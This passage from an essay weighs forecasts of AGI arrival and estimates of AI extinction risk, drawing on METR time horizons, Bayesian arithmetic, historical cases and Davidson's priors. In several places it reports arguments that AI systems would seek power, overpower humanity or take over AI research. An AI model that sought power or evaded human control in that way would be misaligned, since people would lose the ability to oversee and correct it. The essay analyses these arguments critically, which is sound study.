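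The horizon is also much shorter if people want reliable work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. If it doubled every four months, it would take nearly 22 months (5.4 doublings) to reach a working month, eight months longer than the 50% horizon would take. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so on its tests, requiring more reliability makes the forecast date later without changing the trend's slope.

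### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. METR warns that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to examine other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

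Naam thinks the gap between tests and work makes the famous charts badly misleading. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

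A constant 33-fold gap would only cause a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts implied.

The data he relies on can also support a faster trend. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Agents may have improved quickly at finishing longer tasks some of the time, and slowly at finishing them reliably. OpenAI estimated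 these rates itself, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

The average also combines very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

AI has done badly on other tests of less tidy work. METR's November measurements included some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reports that she gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard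 Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has tried to measure open-ended research in terms of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment that let six models each spend up to $10,000 on speeding up the training of a small language model, a task that volunteers had already worked on for two years. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so the models were worth using only on small budgets. Developers have released stronger models since that experiment.

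It is reasonable to forecast that agents will finish month-long programming tasks with checkable answers, but much less reasonable to conclude that they will then be able to do a month's work in any job.

### Two other measures

A single score can mislead even more than a time horizon. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. People can solve all the environments, and the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which let it use OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to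 the model.

Both scores are real, but results from the standard harness are a better measure of how fast models are improving, since the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% happened in a day and came from the software around the model. The second result is more relevant to what people could do with Astra, because anyone with a serious purpose would also add helpful software. Even the standard result was a far larger gain in six months than the March score gave any reason to expect.

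The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on the quirks of any one test because it combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it and GPT-5 scored 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives Astra 166, or 16 points more than GPT-5 in just over a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures use tests with easily checked answers and forecasters derived the rule from METR's own data.

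A similar problem affects the evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models most easily in these fields because they can check answers automatically.

METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reported in November that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier. The estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which grew 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists reservations from METR, including that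 the index may exaggerate real improvement and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*: one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of extra capability. The same trend may therefore look linear on one measure and explosive on another. This is close to Littman's complaint about treating intelligence as a physical quantity, and it is a good reason to distrust claims that intelligence itself is growing exponentially. But a forecast that some model will complete a particular kind of task by 2028 doesn't need such a scale, because people can test it by giving models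 the task.

### How forecasts have fared

In March 2025, METR published a doubling time of seven months for AI time horizons and suggested that it might have fallen to four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 came out nearly a year later, when the seven-month rate implied a horizon of about three hours and the four-month rate implied about seven. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, so the seven-month rate was too slow, but the four-month rate was within the margin of error.

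People who follow the field closely have made similar mistakes. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and found about a month later that those for software engineering were already "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

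Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. According to Naam, it forecast that models would by now complete coding tasks that take people months, but the best reported horizon is about a week. Mowshowitz, however, thinks that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, once again expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

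Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. On Metaculus, a website where people submit and update predictions, the forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a more demanding version. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed.

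Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could do months of programming long before it met that standard. But definitions probably don't explain the whole disagreement. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

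Going from a time horizon to an AGI date also takes judgement. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* suggests a median of three years to AGI, while Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study said little about AGI. Treating a month-long horizon as AGI gives a date in 2027 or 2028. But if AGI also requires good judgement, learning on the job and dealing with colleagues, there is no trend to extend, because nobody has measured those abilities for long enough.

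### Forecasting capability and forecasting danger

Forecasters can predict AI capabilities a year or two ahead without a theory of intelligence. They have predicted progress on checkable software tasks to within a few doublings, and their errors have mostly come from expecting too little. Their forecasts are much less reliable over longer periods or for work that is hard to score automatically, but they can still predict far more than Littman's position allows.

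The premise is stronger when applied to danger. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as saying that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, and that she expects such systems could easily overpower humanity. The first claim extends a trend, and better data could correct it. The second is about what very capable systems could do to people trying to stop them, which time horizons don't measure. Whether the systems would overpower humanity depends on their aims, the access people give them and the precautions developers take.

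A forecast of capability is still useful to someone who is worried about harm. If a bank designed its defences on the assumption that a certain break-in takes a skilled team a month, its security staff can use METR's trend to estimate when an AI agent might manage a month of skilled technical work unaided. They do not need to know how to build AGI to make this estimate, and it would give them a date to plan around. They would have to allow for the difference between a tidy test and a defended network, and they could not use the trend to predict whether anyone will attempt the break-in.

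## How far a missing path lowers the probability

Someone who distrusts METR's trends and sees no path to AGI still has to estimate how likely AGI is. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect arguments that people need not worry about AI because they don't understand some feature of it, and reply that a lack of understanding is no reason to avoid the subject. That reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether not seeing a path should lower anyone's estimate, or by how much.

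Not seeing a path to AGI should somewhat lower the probability that AGI arrives soon. How much it should do so depends on how often people see a path to a technology before it arrives. Similarly, hearing nothing at night is evidence that nobody has broken into your house, and the evidence is stronger if burglars are usually noisy.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In words, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the chance that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, divided by the total chance of the evidence. Let *A* mean that dangerous general AI arrives within 20 years, and let *N* mean that nobody can see a path to it today. Then

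P(*A* | *N*) = P(*N* | *A*) P(*A*) / [P(*N* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*N* | not *A*) P(not *A*)]

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose that before considering whether a path is visible, someone puts the probability that the AI will arrive in time at 10%. This is the prior. Suppose also that if the AI is not going to arrive, there is a 95% chance of seeing no path today. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the AI fails to arrive in 900, and nobody sees a path in 855 of those. If people also miss the path in half of the 100 worlds where the AI does arrive, that adds another 50. The AI therefore arrives in 50 of the 905 worlds where nobody sees a path, so seeing no path lowers the probability from 10% to about 5.5%.

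The answer changes a great deal with the chance of seeing no path when the AI is on its way:

| Chance of seeing no path if the AI arrives | Probability of arrival after seeing no path | Probability of arrival after seeing a path |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

People who disagree about the missing path mostly disagree about the left-hand column. Sceptics who think a path would be visible well in advance can cut their estimate from 10% to 1.2%, but they then have to accept that it should rise to 67% when a path appears. To cut it from 10% to 0.1%, they would have to believe that people spot the path in advance more than 99% of the time.

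How far a missing path lowers the probability also depends on what counts as a path. Since engineers often build things without a theory, the lack of a theory of intelligence is hardly evidence that AGI is far off. The lack of any improving method would be much stronger evidence, but AI developers have a method that is improving.

A missing path lowers the probability of early arrival much more than that of later arrival. Suppose that the 10% is spread evenly over the 20 years and that people tend to notice a path about five years ahead. The chance of seeing no path today might then be 10% if the AI arrives within five years and 90% if it arrives later. The missing path would cut the chance of arrival within five years from 2.5% to about 0.3%, but the chance within 20 years only from 10% to 7.6%. A sceptic could therefore be right that the AI won't arrive soon and still have little reason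 to feel safe about the 2040s.

### Flight and atomic power

In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that experts usually fail to see a technology coming. He writes that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. His main evidence is from the history of flight and nuclear energy.

In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in December 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech in France, joking about how bad he was at predictions, so it is a recollection from seven years later. He made the prediction after a disappointing season with their glider. The glider did fly, though, and over the following months the brothers built a wind tunnel and used it to design a better glider. Wilbur's pessimism is good evidence that an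 inventor can misjudge how far off an invention is, but a careful observer in 1901 could have seen that the brothers' method was improving.

Yudkowsky's other example is Enrico Fermi, who he says was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. The story seems to come from a conversation that the physicist Leo Szilard later recalled. Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

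This is hard to count as a failed forecast, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi still thought nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits that he did not keep the citation.

Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is better documented. He told a meeting of the British Association in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The exact wording differs between Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) and Today in Science History, but newspapers carried the remark around the world within two days. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short item in a New Zealand paper, reported that experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine.

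Yudkowsky presents Rutherford's remark as being about fission, but fission was not discovered until the end of 1938. According to Backreaction, Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce energy. He also had to deal with hype, such as a newspaper report, quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, which announced, supposedly on his authority, that splitting the atom might multiply the available electrical power by 160.

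The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. If he is right, the speech is poor evidence of what the best-informed people could foresee in 1933, although it shows how little the public could learn from them.

The speech annoyed Szilard, who read about it in London. Soon afterwards, while waiting to cross Southampton Row, he thought of a way around the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it as it would a proton. If some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, those two could release four, and so on. Szilard patented the idea without knowing which element would work. Five years later, the discovery of fission pointed to uranium.

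Rutherford's case is therefore the most useful one. He had good reasons to reject one route, but they did not apply to the route that worked. A forecast based on the methods known in 1933 would have missed a reactor that was nine years away. Similarly, a proof that scaling up language models cannot produce AGI would not rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why experts miss what is coming

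One of Yudkowsky's two explanations for these failures is that progress depends on the people who know the most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Szilard kept his patent secret, so a physicist elsewhere could have read every journal in 1935 without learning that anyone had a mechanism in mind. The same could happen with AI, since laboratories test systems before the public sees them. A commenter on the essay agreed but thought the point should be put in terms of probability, because absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence.

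The other explanation is that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with present tools. Frontier work always feels hard, because lower-paid people take over tasks once they become easy. Yudkowsky estimated that a computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, naming a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He took the silence to mean that they had no model of future progress, reasoning that anyone who knows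 what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two.

The anecdote is about one panel, and Yudkowsky is not a neutral witness. He also concedes that the forecast about Winograd schemas had not failed when he wrote, although a new method had reached about 70% accuracy. But his question is still worth asking a confident sceptic.

### Surprises that people remember

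These cases make it hard to believe that people nearly always see a path in advance. But they cannot show that people miss it 90% of the time, because Yudkowsky picked them for being surprising. Suppose 100 important technologies arrived and 20 surprised experts. A writer who chose three examples from those 20 would have a sample in which experts missed the path every time, even though the true rate was 20%.

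Many achievements arrived roughly on schedule, so people rarely cite them as examples of experts being surprised. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon within the decade, engineers could already list most of what they would have to build, and astronauts landed in 1969. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003.

Other technologies seemed near but did not arrive. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958, British scientists announced promising results from ZETA, an early fusion machine. John Cockcroft, who had helped build the accelerator Rutherford was discussing in 1933, said he was 90% certain that the neutrons ZETA produced came from fusion. He was wrong, and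 the scientists withdrew the claim within months. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

AI has a similar record. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A reader on the website MetaFilter objected to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that AI had the opposite problem from the one he described, since it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

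False hopes are a reason to choose a lower prior, since many technologies that experts expect do not arrive on time. They also cast doubt on the 95% figure, which implies that people almost never think they see a path to something that is not coming. If they do so 40% of the time, the figure falls to 60%. With a 10% prior and a 50% chance of missing a real path, the probability after seeing no path then rises from 5.5% to 8.5%. It rises because whether experts see a path tells us little if they often see false paths and miss real ones.

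A fair estimate would need a list of technologies that somebody drew up before knowing how they turned out, along with what experts said about each at the time. Without such a list, the cases above only rule out the extremes. If the chance of missing a real path is between 30% and 80%, and the 95% figure is about right, seeing no path should lower a 10% estimate to between 3% and 9%. That is a real reduction, but not enough to justify dismissing the danger as improbable.

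### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three students, five never reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

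Yudkowsky thinks people fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI before AGI itself existed. There would be plenty of warning signs, but people could always argue about what they meant. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was imminent, and that AI has since passed these milestones without people agreeing that AGI was imminent.

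Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, disagreed with much of this in her essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She points out that real fire alarms do not work this way. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She suspects that alarms mostly help by alerting people who are asleep or in another part of the building.

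Grace also argues that societies often respond to dangers without any single moment of agreement. Small groups of scientists worried that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976, and countries then began to ban those chemicals. Concern about the risks of recombinant DNA spread from a handful of people, despite opposition from their colleagues, before biologists held the Asilomar conference on the subject. In her view, people trade impressions of a danger, a few risk embarrassment by speaking up early, and concern grows if the evidence grows.

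She accepts that the fear of looking frightened probably makes people too slow to act, but she does not think the lack of an alarm is itself a reason to act. Someone whose best guess is that there is nothing to do about AGI should not change course just because no alarm will ever ring. They should look at the available evidence and allow for their own reluctance to seem alarmed.

Grace chose risks that people did act on, so her examples have a selection problem too. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but most countries kept selling it for decades. Even when people eventually act on evidence that builds up gradually, they can act far too late.

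This dispute affects how much a missing path should lower the probability under Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky expected the field to stay in roughly the same state of knowledge until very shortly before AGI. If he is right, people are about as likely to see no path when AGI is ten years away as when it is fifty years away, so a missing path is almost no evidence either way. But the same reasoning would also make every encouraging sign almost worthless as evidence, and Yudkowsky did not treat them all that way. He wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had significantly changed his mind about how hard it is to match human learning. His response fits better with Grace's picture, in which evidence builds up as AGI gets closer. If she is right, both a missing path and new signs of progress are evidence about how far away AGI is.

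### A forecast with no path at all

The 10% prior in these calculations was only an illustration. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tries to work out a reasonable estimate for someone who knows nothing about how AGI might work. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Since then, this person has heard only how many researchers and how much computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

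Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. At the start, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which makes this a uniform prior. The derivation is short:

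1. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The average of this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. Dividing the result of step 3 by the result of step 2 gives the chance that the next *m* years all fail, given that the first *n* did. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
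5. The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Attempts to build AGI have failed for 70 years, since 1956, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81, or about 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years. Davidson applied the rule after 64 years of failure and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

He does not believe that figure, because the uniform prior is far too optimistic. Before any failures, when *n* is 0, the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, a more optimistic forecast than even Herbert Simon's.

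Davidson's modified version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. Call it 1/*N*. The simplest way to get this is to pretend that the field had already failed *N* − 2 times before 1956, which shifts belief towards small values of *p*. Adding those imaginary failures to *n* changes the formula to

*m*/(*n* + *m* + *N* − 1)

When *N* is 2, this is Laplace's rule again. After 70 years of failure, different starting points lead to these results:

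| First-year chance | Chance that AGI would have arrived within the first 70 years | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The middle column shows how surprising the failure so far should be. Someone who began with the uniform prior would have been almost certain that AGI would arrive by now, and should now give that prior almost no weight. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1 in 2 and 1 in 300. After 70 years of failure, Bayes' rule leaves less than 2% of the weight on the optimistic option, and the combined chance of AGI in the next ten years is about 2.8%. Davidson weighs his own assumptions against one another in the same way.

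Someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of being developed in any one year would not be surprised that it hasn't been, and would now lower that chance only to 1 in 370. The forecast therefore depends mostly on what the forecaster believed in 1956, and 70 years without AGI is much weaker evidence against it than it sounds. Davidson concludes that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

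He tries to narrow down the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favors a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and thinks it would be hard to justify anything above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000. But AGI could be grouped with many different sets of technologies, and he admits that choosing among them is highly subjective.

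The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If each year is a trial, Davidson's central assumptions give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The figure rises to 8% if trials depend on the amount of work researchers have done, and to 15% if they depend on the computing power used to develop AI systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so he expected many more trials before 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, allowing for a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. He weighted the different versions by intuition.

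A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear first trial, so it makes no sense to give one a probability and let that shape all later forecasts. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of independent trials. He defends the formula as a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much time or effort AGI will take, and says that other formulas would give similar answers from similar assumptions. This answers the objection to independent trials, but the forecaster still has to choose a starting number with very little evidence.

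The method also ignores most of what people know about AI. When each year is a trial, 1957 and 2027 have the same chance of producing AGI for any given *p*. The formula doesn't account for what current systems can do or for the weaknesses that critics find in them. Davidson meant his result to be a starting point that other evidence could move up or down. He published it in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and it doesn't take into account that language models can now write working programs.

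Even so, the method is a fair way to estimate the chance of AGI from ignorance alone. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100, the formula gives an 11% chance of AGI over the next 20 years, close to the illustrative prior of 10%. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, it gives 5%. If people miss a real path half the time, seeing no path would lower that 5% to about 2.8%. The probability of dangerous AGI could be much lower. But a person who knows nothing about how to build AGI and counts the missing path as evidence against it can still give AGI a probability of a few percent.

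## How much weight speculative risk estimates deserve

A government that accepted even a few percent chance of human extinction from AI at face value would have reason to spend enormous sums on preventing it, and perhaps to stop AI development altogether. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any such estimate.

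Narayanan and Kapoor ask how people would react to an announcement that aliens have an 80% chance of landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would accept the number without seeing the evidence. They think people often accept forecasts of extinction by AI without such evidence because they are used to probabilities that come from a sound method. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by pointing to records of similar events, deriving the number from a reliable model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

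### Looking for similar events

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. No single class is ever the correct one, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

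Extinction by AI has much less precedent. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

They admit that this is a matter of degree, and some serious dangers have reference classes that are almost as poor. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, which is very little evidence for judging whether a present conflict will turn nuclear. Governments have to make that judgement anyway, though they at least know that the weapons work.

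Narayanan and Kapoor also depend on a reference class. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did through factories. A critical response, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. They could answer that people can draw a general lesson from history without getting a probability from it. But if past technologies are too different from AI to show how dangerous it is, they are also weak evidence that society will absorb it safely.

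### Looking for a theory

In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Among real risks, asteroid impacts come closest to allowing this kind of estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

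Some forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the work on asteroids, and it does not address whether people would lose control of AGI.

Other researchers have tried to fill that gap with theorems about power-seeking. Suppose a robot can turn left, which leads to a single outcome, or right, which keeps three other outcomes open. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, its favourite lies to the right three times out of four. For most goals, then, the robot does best by keeping its options open. The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated settings, and some people use them to argue that AI systems with many different goals would try to take power from humanity.

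In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind. Even the robot example leaves large gaps. We can't assume that every goal is equally likely, because training shapes an AI system's goals, and a robot turning right is very different from an AI system disempowering humanity. The theorems cannot supply a probability of catastrophe, but that is no evidence that AI systems will be safe, because nobody has a good theory of that either.

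### The persuasion tournament

Without records or a theory, forecasters are left with subjective probabilities, numbers that state how strongly they believe something. The best evidence about these comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters estimated various risks and tried to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

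| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper-quartile risk estimate is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor found no special knowledge or models in the participants' reasons. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades people to hand over critical systems, while others imagined a less worrying one that looks for resources in space.

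A spread this wide means that many of the estimates must be badly wrong, but it doesn't show which ones, so disagreement alone is no reason to choose the lowest. Someone with no idea whether to trust the experts' median or the superforecasters' could average the two and get 1.7%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike, is 1.1%.

Defenders of these forecasts say that people make predictions about AI anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words. "Negligible" might mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. But people interpret numbers very differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a number about a thousand times smaller before using that label.

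A better defence is that stating a probability commits people to other claims, which may be easier to check. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled attack shut down a national power grid. The sceptic must then put the chance of such an attack at one in a thousand or less, since a higher chance would by itself push the overall risk above one in a million. A sceptic who thinks such an attack is fairly likely has to change one of the two estimates.

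Forecasters can also do well on events without close precedents. Those on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the answer within months, whereas nobody could ever be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction.

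### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good record is reason enough to trust an estimate of extinction risk. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. They also give a mathematical argument that a forecaster can have a good record while greatly overestimating rare risks.

One thought experiment involves two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. The question is how many forecasts it would take for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

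The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, while the Brier score uses the squared error. If *ε* is G's minimum of 0.01, the calculation goes like this:

1. The minimum affects only a fraction *ε* of the questions.
2. On those questions, G's expected score is worse by roughly *ε* under the logarithmic rule and *ε*² under the Brier score.
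3. Averaged over all the questions, the gap shrinks to roughly *ε*² or *ε*³.
4. Chance affects the scores too. With a variance of about 0.1 per question, the average over *N* questions varies by about √(0.1/*N*).
5. For the gap to stand out, *N* has to be on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ under the logarithmic rule or 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier score.

That makes a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks.

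This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where G's minimum matters, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. A direct check needs even fewer forecasts. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because correct 1% forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time.

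Such a test could catch people who exaggerate rare risks in general. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble extinction by AI, and someone accurate about bank failures may still be very wrong about AI. The missing reference class therefore remains the main obstacle, and the two-forecaster example adds less to the argument than readers might assume from its huge numbers.

### Are the estimates too high?

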